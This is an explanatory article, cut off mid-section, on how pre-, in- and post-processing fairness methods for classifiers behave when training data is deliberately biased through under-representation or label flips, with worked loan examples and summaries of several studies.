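# How pre-, in- and post-processing fairness methods hold up when training data is biased

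## What is compared, and how is training data biased on purpose?

Group fairness research in machine learning studies classifiers that treat one demographic group worse than another. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones, and in this literature it nearly always sorts people into two classes, such as likely or unlikely to repay a loan. Researchers have published hundreds of methods for narrowing the gaps between groups. Most of these methods learn from the same records as the classifier they correct, and those records may leave out members of one group or give them the wrong label. To measure how these flaws affect each method, researchers deliberately introduce them into training data in known amounts.

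### Measuring the gap between groups

Each person in such a data set has some features (income, past employment), a group and a label. One of the two labels, such as "good credit risk", is the outcome a person would want and is called favourable. Anyone who truly has the favourable label is a positive, and everyone else is a negative. A group's base rate is its share of positives. An ordinary learner such as logistic regression is trained to find the rule that best fits the training labels, without regard to group. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. When a fairness method builds on an ordinary learner, that learner is called its base classifier.

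Three measures of unfairness recur, and Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, report all of them. Write Y for the true label and Ŷ for the prediction, with 1 as the favourable value, and G for the group, either a (advantaged) or d (disadvantaged). The statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap between groups in the share of people who receive the favourable prediction:

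$$\mathrm{SPD} = |\Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid G=a) - \Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid G=d)|$$

An SPD of zero is demographic parity. The equal opportunity difference (EOD) considers positives only. It is the gap in the true positive rate (TPR), the share of positives who receive the favourable prediction:

$$\mathrm{EOD} = |\Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) - \Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, G=d)|$$

Zero here is equal opportunity. Equalised odds is stricter, since it also requires equal false positive rates (FPR), the share of negatives who receive the favourable prediction anyway. Sharma and colleagues average the two gaps into one number:

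$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\mathrm{TPR}_a - \mathrm{TPR}_d| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\mathrm{FPR}_a - \mathrm{FPR}_d|$$

All three run from 0 to 1. Because of the absolute values, none of them reveals which group comes off better.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loan applicants, 600 are in the advantaged group and 400 in the disadvantaged group, and half of each group would repay. A classifier accepts 270 of the 300 advantaged applicants who would repay and 30 of the 300 who would not. In the disadvantaged group, it accepts 140 of the 200 who would repay and 40 of the 200 who would not. The acceptance rates are 50% and 45%, so the SPD is only 0.05. The true positive rates are 90% and 70%, so the EOD is 0.20. With false positive rates of 10% and 20%, the equalised-odds measure is 0.15. The classifier looks nearly fair on SPD alone, but only because it accepts some uncreditworthy people in the disadvantaged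 group in place of creditworthy ones it rejects. This is the standard complaint against demographic parity. Sharma (2026) observes in *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions* that a decision-maker could satisfy it by choosing the best candidates from one group and choosing at random from the other.

A perfect classifier would score zero on all three measures here only because the two base rates are equal. If they differed, it would violate demographic parity even though it made no mistakes.

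A fairness violation of 0.1 in one paper may be larger or smaller than 0.1 in another, because papers do not always measure violations the same way. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, measure equalised odds by the largest difference between any group's rate and the overall rate, whereas Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, divide each group's rate by the overall rate.

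### Three places to intervene

Fairness methods fall into three families according to where they act. Pre-processing changes the training data before learning starts, so it requires access to that data. In-processing changes the training itself, usually by adding a fairness constraint or a penalty for unfairness. Post-processing adjusts the finished model's outputs, for example by using a separate cut-off score for each group. Akpinar and colleagues consider post-processing best suited to cases where only the predictions are available. Defrance and colleagues point out that the operator may need to know each person's group at the moment of decision.

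In-processing is the most popular family. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some using more than one. In theory, the choice of family should matter less than these separate literatures suggest. Sharma shows that the most accurate rule under a given fairness constraint can take the form of altered data, weighted training or adjusted cut-offs. In practice, however, the implementations' results diverge once the training data is biased.

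### Biasing the data in measured doses

The usual procedure for biasing training data on purpose comes from *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019), where it was devised to prove that a fairness constraint can, under certain conditions, undo the damage done by the bias. The procedure leaves the advantaged group's records unchanged. In the disadvantaged group, it keeps each positive with probability β_pos and each negative with probability β_neg, and discards the rest. It then relabels each remaining positive as a negative with probability ν. Because removal comes first, β_pos and β_neg refer to people's true labels rather than the recorded ones.

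If the disadvantaged group starts with P positives and N negatives, the training data will on average contain

$$\beta_{pos}(1-\nu)P \ \text{ recorded positives and } \ \beta_{neg}N + \beta_{pos}\,\nu P \ \text{ recorded negatives.}$$

For the 400 disadvantaged applicants in the example, that gives the following.

| Setting | Recorded positives | Recorded negatives | Recorded base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
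| No bias | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| β_pos = 0.25 | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| ν = 0.75 | 50 | 350 | 12.5% |
| β_pos = β_neg = 0.25 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The second row is selective under-representation, which removes people at a rate that depends on their label, and the third is label bias. Both leave 50 visible positives, but selective under-representation removes 150 creditworthy people and shrinks the data set to 850, while label bias keeps those people and their features but labels them as bad borrowers. The last row is uniform under-representation, which makes the group smaller without changing its base rate. The bias can also favour the group. With β_neg = 0.25 and every positive kept, the disadvantaged group would show 200 positives and 50 negatives, a base rate of 80%.

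All of these biases have counterparts in practice. Loan files can under-represent a group that lenders used to turn away because, as Sharma notes, they cover only the people the decision-maker selected. Selective under-representation may have affected the Dutch tax administration's data on benefit fraud, which relied heavily on tips from citizens. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) suggests that citizens were plausibly quicker to report a foreign national than a Dutch one. The same paper's example of label bias is a US health-care algorithm that used a patient's costs as the label for medical need, although less money had historically been spent on black patients with the same needs.

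The recipe simplifies these cases considerably. Whether a record disappears or changes its label depends only on the person's group and true label, so the missing positives are a random draw from all the positives in the group. Real tips and spending surely depend on other things too. Favier and colleagues make the same assumption in their theory and say they need this simplification for the mathematics. It plainly fails in some fields, such as medical imaging, where annotators outline a tumour or a skin lesion by hand. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that cluster along the edges of the object, quite unlike independent flips.

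### The experiment, and why the test data stays clean

Sharma and colleagues applied this procedure to one synthetic data set and four standard ones: Adult Income, Bank Marketing, German Credit and COMPAS, which contains records of US defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending. They set test data aside, using the original split where one existed and otherwise holding back 30%. They then injected bias into the training data only, trained each fairness method on it, and measured error and unfairness on the test data. The reference was a plain logistic regression trained on the original data.

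β_pos and β_neg each took ten values from 0.1 to 1.0, in every combination. Label bias ran separately, with ν going from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. That makes 110 versions of each training set, two of which are simply the original data, and the team repeated the whole procedure five times to even out chance. The layout of the grid matters for reading the results. Of the 100 combinations of β_pos and β_neg, 45 make the disadvantaged group look worse than it is, 45 make it look better and 10 are uniform, so an average over the grid mixes opposite distortions. And although Blum and Stangl's model allows label bias and under-representation together, this design never combines them.

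The team looked above all for stability, meaning that error and unfairness on the clean test data change little as the injected bias changes. A stable classifier can still be inaccurate. In the loan example, a classifier that rejects everybody is perfectly stable and perfectly fair on all three measures, but it is wrong about half of the applicants.

Akpinar and colleagues built a software tool that uses the same approach. It treats the starting data as unbiased, injects bias into the training portion and compares predictions with the original labels. They strongly recommend synthetic data because any bias already in the starting data makes the comparison less reliable. The same concern applies to the standard benchmarks.

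Outside such experiments, people usually split the available data at random and test on the part held back. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) points out that a random split presumably gives the test set the same bias as the training set. Suppose a classifier in the loan example is perfect, accepting the 500 true positives and nobody else. Here is how it would score on a clean test set and on two biased ones.

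| Test data | Error | SPD | EOD | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β_pos = 0.25 | 0% | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| ν = 0.75 | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

Under-representation makes the perfect classifier look biased on SPD, because only 20% of the disadvantaged people left in the test set deserve acceptance. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if selection disadvantages only one group, a truly fair model will usually show a demographic parity gap on the selected data, however much data there is. Under label bias, the 150 mislabelled people count as false positives, which raises both the error and the equalised-odds measure.

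The reverse mistake, judging an unfair method to be fair, is more dangerous. A method that enforces demographic parity on the under-represented data, in both training and testing, must accept 125 of the 250 remaining disadvantaged people to match the advantaged group's 50%. It might accept all 50 positives and 75 of the negatives. The SPD on the test set is then zero, and the method looks successful. Applied to the real population, the same rule accepts all 200 positives and those 75 negatives, which is 69% of the group, so the true SPD is 0.19.

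Accuracy can be just as misleading. Under the label bias in the table, a classifier that judges the advantaged group perfectly and rejects every disadvantaged applicant has an error of 5% on the biased test set, against 15% for the perfect classifier. This comparison would suggest that fairness lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. On the true labels, the first classifier has an error of 20% and the perfect classifier has an error of zero.

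EOD stays at zero in every row because the true positive rate of the surviving or correctly labelled positives is, on average, the same as that of all positives. This holds whenever they are a random sample of all positives. If the removed or mislabelled positives are also the hardest to classify, EOD on biased data will be wrong as well. Even when the sample is random, 50 people give a noisier estimate than 200.

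The same thing happens in simulations. Akpinar and colleagues injected under-representation and applied a pre-processing method that removes correlations between group membership and the other features. The method seemed to improve the model as the bias grew when it was evaluated on the biased data, but it made no significant difference when evaluated on the original labels. Calibration can be misleading too. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people who receive a score of 70% turn out to be positives. In simulations reported in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the predictor stayed calibrated to the biased labels at every level of label bias, but its calibration against the true labels got steadily worse as the bias increased.

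Few data sets hold both a biased and a better label for the same people, but Defrance and colleagues found one covering 856 school pupils. Its biased labels are people's guesses about how each pupil would do, and its better labels are how the pupils actually did. The team trained fairness methods on the guesses and then scored them against both sets of labels. More fairness went with less accuracy, the usual trade-off, when the methods were scored on the guesses, but with more accuracy when they were scored on the actual outcomes. The methods that had looked better on the guesses did worse on the actual outcomes. This is one small data set, and the actual outcomes are probably somewhat biased too, but the biased labels came from human judgement rather than from researchers flipping labels at random.

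## What does each bias do to a classifier with no fairness correction?

An ordinary classifier estimates each person's probability of being a positive and accepts anyone above one half, because that rule makes the fewest errors. Biased training data distorts the estimates, so the classifier in effect applies a different cutoff to the true probabilities.

### How far the cutoff moves

Take all the members of the disadvantaged group who share one set of features, and let η be the true share of positives among them. Assume for now that the classifier can see which group a person belongs to and has enough data to learn the recorded share of positives exactly. A share β_pos·η + β_neg·(1 − η) of them stays in the training data, and a share β_pos·(1 − ν)·η stays with a positive label. The classifier therefore learns

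$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\beta_{pos}(1-\nu)\,\eta}{\beta_{pos}\,\eta + \beta_{neg}(1-\eta)}$$

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive an equivalent expression.

Without label bias, this multiplies the true odds by β_pos/β_neg. Consider 100 disadvantaged loan applicants who each have an 80% chance of repaying. On average, 80 repay (positives) and 20 don't (negatives), so the true odds are 4 to 1. With β_pos = 0.25 and β_neg = 1, only 20 of the positives stay in the training data, along with all 20 negatives, so the chance of repaying appears to be 50%. A disadvantaged applicant now needs a true repayment probability of 0.8 to get a loan, while an advantaged applicant still needs only 0.5.

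Label bias can be harsher. With no removals, the learned probability is (1 − ν)η. At ν = 0.75 it never exceeds 0.25, even for applicants who are certain to repay, so the classifier rejects the whole group. To be accepted, an applicant needs a true probability of at least 1/(2(1 − ν)), which reaches 1 at ν = 0.5. Sharma and colleagues injected ten levels of label bias, five of them at or above ν = 0.5, where an ideal uncorrected classifier has no reason to accept anyone in the group.

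For ν below 0.5, the two biases together give a cutoff of

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1-2\nu)\,\beta_{pos}/\beta_{neg}}$$

Adding a modest ν = 0.2 to β_pos = 0.25 raises it from 0.8 to 0.87.

Under uniform under-representation, β_pos/β_neg equals 1 and the cutoff stays at 0.5 however many records are missing. The only effect is less precise estimates. With β_pos = β_neg = 0.25, the classifier has 100 disadvantaged applicants to learn from instead of 400, which roughly doubles the random error in anything it must learn from that group alone.

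The harm depends on how many people fall between the old cutoff and the new one. Suppose the 400 disadvantaged applicants and the 600 advantaged applicants are each split into four equal blocks, with repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. As before, half of each group would repay. Throughout, the classifier accepts 80% of the advantaged applicants who would repay.

| Training data | Cutoff for the disadvantaged group | Their true positive rate | EOD |
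|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.5 | 80% | 0 |
| β_pos = β_neg = 0.25 | 0.5 | 80% | 0 |
| β_pos = 0.25 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.35 |
| β_neg = 0.25 | 0.2 | 95% | 0.15 |
| ν = 0.2 | 0.625 | 80% | 0 |
| ν = 0.75 | none accepted | 0% | 0.80 |

The row for ν = 0.2 shows no harm only because nobody in this population has a probability between 0.5 and 0.625. Sparse borderline cases may partly explain why uncorrected logistic regression stayed relatively stable in the main comparison by Sharma and colleagues.

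If the features fully determined the label, every true probability would be 0 or 1, and β_pos = 0.25 would do no harm given enough data. Blum and Stangl give an example in which the features don't determine the label, and even the best rule misclassifies a third of the group on each side of its boundary. If only one in three of the group's positives is kept, negatives outnumber positives even on the favourable side, so the rule with the lowest error on the biased data rejects the entire group.

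None of this changes the ranking within the group. Sharma and Deshpande prove that an applicant who was more likely to repay than another member of the group keeps the higher score on the biased data. The same holds for label flips in other fields. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a gamma-ray astronomy paper, describes finding the threshold as the only difficulty when flips depend only on the true class. If a logistic regression fits the true probabilities well, β_pos = 0.25 would lower its coefficient for membership of the disadvantaged group by 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) and leave its other weights unchanged. Label bias is not a constant shift like this, so it can distort the other weights too.

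### When the classifier cannot see the group

Many systems leave group membership out of the features. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, start from the identity that governs this case:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\; p(a \mid x)$$

The classifier learns an average of the two groups' patterns linking features (x) to labels (y), weighted by how likely a person with those features is to belong to each group (a).

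Suppose that applicants with the same features are equally likely to repay regardless of group, and let q be the share of them who are disadvantaged. Under label bias, the learned probability is then (1 − qν)η. If the features are unrelated to group membership, q is 0.4 for everyone in the loan example, and ν = 0.75 puts the cutoff at 0.71 for both groups. The bias creates no gap between the groups, but some creditworthy applicants in both are rejected. If the features identify the group perfectly, q is 1 for every disadvantaged applicant and 0 for every advantaged one, so hiding group membership from the classifier makes no difference. Real data lies between these two extremes. Features that reveal the group, alone or in combination, are called proxies.

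### Injecting the biases into real data

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran the experiment on five tabular data sets and two collections of medical images. They used Adult twice, once with gender and once with marital status as the group, for a total of eight pairs of data set and attribute. They trained classifiers with no fairness component and withheld the group attribute from the inputs. They added the biases only to the training and validation data, and ran each experiment ten times.

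The team simulated under-representation by removing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group, regardless of label. They simulated label bias by flipping 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative. To measure proxy strength, they trained a second classifier to predict the group from the other features. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect identification. The table gives average EOD on the untouched test data, for logistic regression on the tabular sets and neural networks on the images.

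| Data set and attribute | Proxy strength | No bias | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
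| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing 80% of the group never moved the average gap by more than 0.03. On Adult, flipping a fifth of the high-earning women's labels did as much damage as deleting every woman from the training data. The true positive rate for women fell from 0.53 to 0.40 with a fifth of the labels flipped and to 0.05 with all of them flipped, while the rate for men stayed at about 0.6. This roughly fits the cutoff formula, under which a classifier that could identify women perfectly would accept none of them beyond ν = 0.5. This classifier, with a proxy strength of 0.93, accepted very few. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive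 and true negative rates over everyone, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so a developer watching that number could easily miss the drop for women.

Some rows are too noisy to support strong conclusions. The German Credit gap of 0.07 has a standard deviation of 0.13 across repetitions. Each test set held 100 of that data set's 1,000 records, including only about 11 young people with good credit, so changing one prediction moved their true positive rate by about nine percentage points.

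The four pairs with proxy strength above 0.9 also have the four largest gaps when all positives are flipped. Flipping hardly affects COMPAS and Folktables, which have the weakest proxies. In Folktables the disadvantaged group makes up only 11% of the records, so flipping all of its positives corrupts a small part of the data, and the true positive rates fall moderately in both groups, from 0.83 to 0.75 and from 0.79 to 0.66.

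On COMPAS, by contrast, the gap stays flat because the classifier misses many more positives in both groups. Flipping every positive label in the disadvantaged group to negative lowers logistic regression's true positive rate from 0.85 to 0.22 in the advantaged group and from 0.68 to 0.07 in the disadvantaged one. A support vector classifier ends up accepting nobody, which gives it a perfect EOD of zero. This is the blended case from the previous section, made worse because the disadvantaged group is a large part of the data.

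The eight pairs differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot establish that proxies cause the difference. Ceccon and colleagues therefore also varied proxy strength within a data set, repeatedly deleting the feature most strongly correlated with the group and retraining. As the proxies weakened, the gap grew more slowly with label bias, most clearly on Adult, which had strong proxies to begin with. The direction of this change matches the derivation, but the deleted features may also have carried information about income, so part of the slowdown could come from the classifier having less information to predict from.

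### The same pattern in medical images

Jones and Glocker use "subgroup separability" to mean how easily a person's group can be identified, and measure it the same way as proxy strength. They took eleven combinations of medical images and attributes, marked 25% of one group's positives as healthy, and trained ten disease classifiers on the biased labels and ten on the clean ones. Where separability was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

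In that comparison, all six combinations with separability above 0.9 are chest X-rays and all five below it are photographs of skin or retinas, so the effect of separability is hard to separate from other differences between these collections. The 0.9 threshold is also uncertain. Skin type in Fitzpatrick17k has a separability of 0.89 in both studies, yet Ceccon and colleagues found a significant rise in EOD there after flipping only 20% of positives. The studies may disagree because Ceccon and colleagues split the skin types differently and measured EOD instead of accuracy.

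In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) avoid much of this problem by using a single data set of mammograms. They trained a network to recognise dense breast tissue and grouped the images in two ways. One was by the three manufacturers of the imaging machines, which a network could tell apart perfectly, and the other was into random thirds, which it could not tell apart at all. In one group at a time, they changed the labels to non-dense for 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories. They then chose a cutoff that would wrongly flag 10% of the non-dense images in a validation set with either clean or equally biased labels. The table shows the true positive rate of the group with the wrong labels.

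| Mislabelled group | Share of data | Clean training labels | Biased training, clean validation | Both biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

Wrong labels in a small, recognisable group did nearly all their harm to that group, whereas with wrong labels in a random third, the classifier performed equally on all three thirds. In the last column, the cutoff was also set using biased labels. Dense images marked as non-dense then count as false alarms, which pushes the cutoff up. Clean validation labels repaired almost all of the damage for the random third and for Hologic, as the theory would suggest if the ranking was still intact. They did not fix the problem for Fujifilm or GE, whose scores had dropped relative to the rest while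 a single cutoff still applied to all images.

These groups are machine brands, and whether demographic groups behave the same way is untested. Label bias may also change how separable groups are. In image segmentation, Parikh and colleagues found that it made the groups easier to distinguish in the network's internal features. A network is more likely to learn group membership when membership helps predict the biased label.

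### Is it better to leave the group out?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that when the disadvantaged group's labels are unreliable, it may be preferable to omit the group from training altogether. They compared omission with keeping the whole group at a 20% flip rate, and omission gave the smaller average gap in six of the eight pairs.

The evidence for this is weak, because in five of those six pairs the difference is smaller than its standard deviation. The clear exception is Adult by marital status, where omission narrowed the gap by 0.13, but there it helped even with clean labels. Without unmarried people in the training data, the classifier applied the married group's pattern to everyone, and the true positive rate of unmarried people rose from 0.29 to 0.37. By contrast, omitting women from the Adult training data lowered their true positive rate from 0.53 to 0.41. Omission works when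 the pattern learned from the advantaged group also fits the other group, which a biased data set does not guarantee. The finding is better read as a warning that adding records with biased labels may not help.

### Why missing records sometimes matter

Ceccon and colleagues say that the fairness literature overemphasises under-representation. Their experiments support this for uniform under-representation, the kind they injected. The derivation also predicts that uniform removal has little effect, so their result is consistent with selective under-representation causing harm, which they did not test.

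The number of missing records is a poor guide to the harm either bias does, as the Adult dataset shows. About 11% of the women in Adult have the favourable label, an income above $50,000. Removing 80% of all the women leaves the cutoff at 0.5. Removing 80% of only the high-earning women deletes about 9% of the women's records, but it raises the cutoff to 0.83 for a classifier that can identify women.

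Selective removal and label bias can have the same effect. For an ideal classifier that sees the group, flipping 20% of the positive labels and removing 40% of the positive examples both put the cutoff at 0.625. The rise in Adult's gender gap from 0.08 to 0.21 therefore roughly indicates what removing 40% of high-earning women might do, although none of these studies tested this.

Removing a group's examples uniformly can also do harm if the group needs its own rule and too few examples remain to learn it. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on data in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100% while the total size stayed constant. On one set of chest X-rays, the model did as well on older patients when the fine-tuning data contained none of them as when it contained only them. But on a collection of skin images, accuracy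 on images from one source was almost ten percentage points lower when the fine-tuning data contained none of them.

The distance between groups in the model's internal representation before the further training helped predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data, whereas a group's scarcity in the earlier data and the model's initial performance on it did not. Alloula and colleagues also prove a limited version of this for the case where only the model's last layer changes. If the model represents positives from the two groups almost identically, and does the same for negatives, then changing the mix of groups can have little effect on the difference in accuracy between them.

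## How do the tested methods work, and where does biased data enter them?

Sharma and colleagues compared nine fairness methods. Eight come from AIF360, an open-source toolkit. For the ninth, adaptive reweighing, they used code from the method's inventors. They left out some other AIF360 methods that needed too much computing power or were too sensitive to their settings. Seven of the nine methods used either logistic regression or a linear support vector machine as the base classifier, while prejudice remover and GerryFair used only logistic regression.

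All nine methods learn from recorded labels, but they compute different quantities from those labels, and biased data distorts only some of these quantities. In the four-block loan population, the best rule accepts the top two blocks, whose repayment probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. Here is how that rule looks on clean data and on two biased versions.

| Measured in the disadvantaged group | Clean data | β_pos = 0.25 | ν = 0.75 |
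|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Share accepted | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 46% |

Selective under-representation changes the mix of people in the data, which distorts any measure that depends on it. Label bias keeps everyone in the data, so the share accepted is still correct, but 120 of the creditworthy people the rule accepts now count as false positives. Only the true positive rate stays correct under both biases, as long as the missing or mislabelled positives are chosen at random.

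The next table lists the recorded quantities that steer each method's correction.

| Method | Family | Steered by | Needs the group at prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Pre-processing | Base rates | Only if it is a feature |
| Adaptive reweighing | Pre-processing | The rates in the chosen fairness constraint | Only if it is a feature |
| Exponentiated gradient | In-processing | The rates in the chosen constraint, and error | Only if it is a feature |
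| Grid search | In-processing | The same | Only if it is a feature |
| Prejudice remover | In-processing | Shares accepted, and fit to the labels | Yes |
| GerryFair | In-processing | False positive rates or shares accepted, and error | Only if it is a feature |
| Equalised-odds adjustment | Post-processing | True and false positive rates, and error | Yes |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Post-processing | Base rates and one error rate | Yes |
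| Reject-option classification | Post-processing | Whichever fairness measure sets its band | Yes |

The calculations below use the same population and again assume a classifier that takes group membership as an input and learns each block's recorded share of positives exactly.

### Reweighing

Reweighing, which AIF360's documentation credits to Kamiran and Calders, gives every training record a weight that depends only on its group a and its recorded label y:

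$$W(a,y) = \frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y,a)}$$

The numerator is the share of records that would fall in this combination if label and group were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Combinations rarer than expected get a weight above 1, and the base classifier then trains on the weighted records. The method needs the group and label of each training record and a learner that accepts weights, but no tuning or repeated training.

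| Group and recorded label | Records, β_pos = 0.25 | Weight | Records, ν = 0.75 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, positive | 300 | 0.82 | 300 | 0.70 |
| Advantaged, negative | 300 | 1.18 | 300 | 1.30 |
| Disadvantaged, positive | 50 | 2.06 | 50 | 2.80 |
| Disadvantaged, negative | 200 | 0.74 | 350 | 0.74 |

Under selective under-representation, the removals cut the odds of repayment in the disadvantaged group to a quarter of their true value. The weights multiply those odds by 2.06/0.74, or 2.8, which brings them to 0.7 times their true value. In the advantaged group, the weights alone multiply the odds by 0.82/1.18, which is also 0.7. Both groups therefore have the same cutoff, a true repayment probability of 1/(1 + 0.7), or about 0.59. This is stricter than the ideal 0.5 because the overall share of positives is still too low, but nobody in the four-block population has a probability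 between 0.5 and 0.59, so both groups' true positive rates return to 80%.

However, reweighing does not restore the missing records. The disadvantaged group still has a total weight of 250 rather than 400, and a few records account for more of it. At β_pos = 0.1, only 20 of the group's positives remain, each with a weight of 4.3, so any unusual record among them counts more than four times.

Label bias is harder to undo. The advantaged group's cutoff becomes 1.30/(0.70 + 1.30), or 0.65. In the disadvantaged group, an applicant with true probability η has a recorded probability of 0.25η, and the weighted evidence balances when

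$$2.8 \times 0.25\,\eta = 0.743\,(1 - 0.25\,\eta)$$

which gives η = 0.84. The cutoffs stay apart because the mislabelled positives remain in the data as negatives, and they are most common among the best applicants. Of the 100 people in the top block, about 68 are creditworthy people with a bad label, against about 8 in the bottom block. One weight for all the group's negatives cannot match both. In this population the EOD falls from 0.80 without correction to 0.35 with reweighing.

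Blum and Stangl analyse a variant that would do better here. It leaves the advantaged group's weights unchanged and raises the weight of the disadvantaged group's recorded positives until positives make up the same share of both groups. In the loan data that takes a weight of 7, which puts both cutoffs at exactly 0.5. The standard version also raises the disadvantaged group's odds sevenfold relative to the advantaged group's, but it keeps the overall share of positives at the recorded 35%. That makes the cutoffs higher for both groups, and the higher the cutoffs, the more label bias hurts the disadvantaged group.

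Reweighing also relies on the assumption that the groups' true base rates are equal. Suppose the data is perfectly clean, and 50% of the advantaged applicants but only 25% of the disadvantaged ones would repay. The recorded gap is real, but reweighing removes it anyway. An advantaged applicant now needs a repayment probability of 0.60, and a disadvantaged one needs 0.33. Without label bias, the general rule is

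$$\text{cutoff odds for a group} = \frac{\text{the group's true odds}}{\text{overall recorded odds}}$$

Selective under-representation enters only through the denominator, which is the same for both groups. When β_pos = 0.25 is combined with the unequal base rates, the cutoffs become 0.65 and 0.38. Reweighing therefore cancels any real difference between the groups along with the injected bias. Someone who wants demographic parity may welcome that, but someone who wants equally risky applicants treated alike will consider it an overcorrection. The recorded data cannot show how much of the gap is real. AIF360's documentation specifies a data set with true labels as the input, but the code can count only the recorded labels.

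### Adaptive reweighing

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, search for the weights by trial instead of computing them from base rates. They start from a picture of how the bias arose: whoever labelled the data stayed as close to the true labels as possible while introducing a certain amount of unfairness. If "close" means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the true labels have a simple form. For demographic parity with two labels, it comes down to

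$$\text{true odds} = e^{\lambda_g} \times \text{recorded odds}$$

with one unknown number λ_g for each group g.

The algorithm finds these numbers in a loop. It trains the base classifier with equal weights and measures how far each group's rate is from the overall rate. If a group's rate is too low, the algorithm raises λ_g in proportion to the shortfall. It then weights the group's recorded positives by e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and its recorded negatives by 1/(1 + e^λ), and retrains. After a fixed number of rounds it returns the last classifier.

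Although the paper's title refers to label bias, selective under-representation is the bias that multiplies the odds by a constant factor. Correcting random label flips requires a different factor for each applicant. At ν = 0.75, restoring the true odds takes a factor of about 4 for someone with a 10% chance of repaying and 31 for someone with a 90% chance. The method can still work, because a yes-or-no decision only requires the right cutoff. If the advantaged group's cutoff stays near 0.5, any factor between 4.7 and 12.3 makes the classifier accept the top two disadvantaged blocks. Ordinary reweighing stops at 3.8 in this example, but an adaptive search for equal opportunity would keep increasing the factor because a gap in true positive rates would remain.

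Jiang and Nachum measure violations on the observed labels, because the true ones are unknown. How accurate those measurements are depends on the constraint. For equal opportunity, using observed labels does little harm if the flips are random, since the recorded true positive rate is still correct. The equalised-odds version keeps separate numbers for positives and negatives and also tries to equalise recorded false positive rates, which label bias inflates. Sharma and colleagues used the equalised-odds version of both this method and exponentiated gradient.

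When the rate in the training data can't be trusted, a method can use a rate from outside the data instead. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", then trained a classifier to predict "2" for 10% of images. It was 96.2% accurate on the true labels, compared with 88.2% without correction and 97.9% after training on the true labels. But the 10% target was the rate in the true labels, which a lender with only biased files wouldn't know.

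### Exponentiated gradient and grid search

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, treat fair classification as a game between two procedures. A learner tries to make the total cost small, and a penalty-setter tries to make it large:

$$\min_Q \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \text{error}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(\text{violation}_k(Q) - \text{allowance}_k\big)$$

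Here Q is a mixture of classifiers, k indexes the fairness constraints, and the sum of the penalties λ is capped. The method computes both the error and the violations from the training records.

Each round has three steps.

1. The penalty-setter divides its budget among the constraints. Each share grows exponentially with the violations accumulated so far, which gives the method its name.
2. The learner converts the penalties into a cost for accepting or rejecting each training record, and trains the base classifier once on those costs.
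3. The algorithm measures the new classifier's violations and adds them to the running totals.

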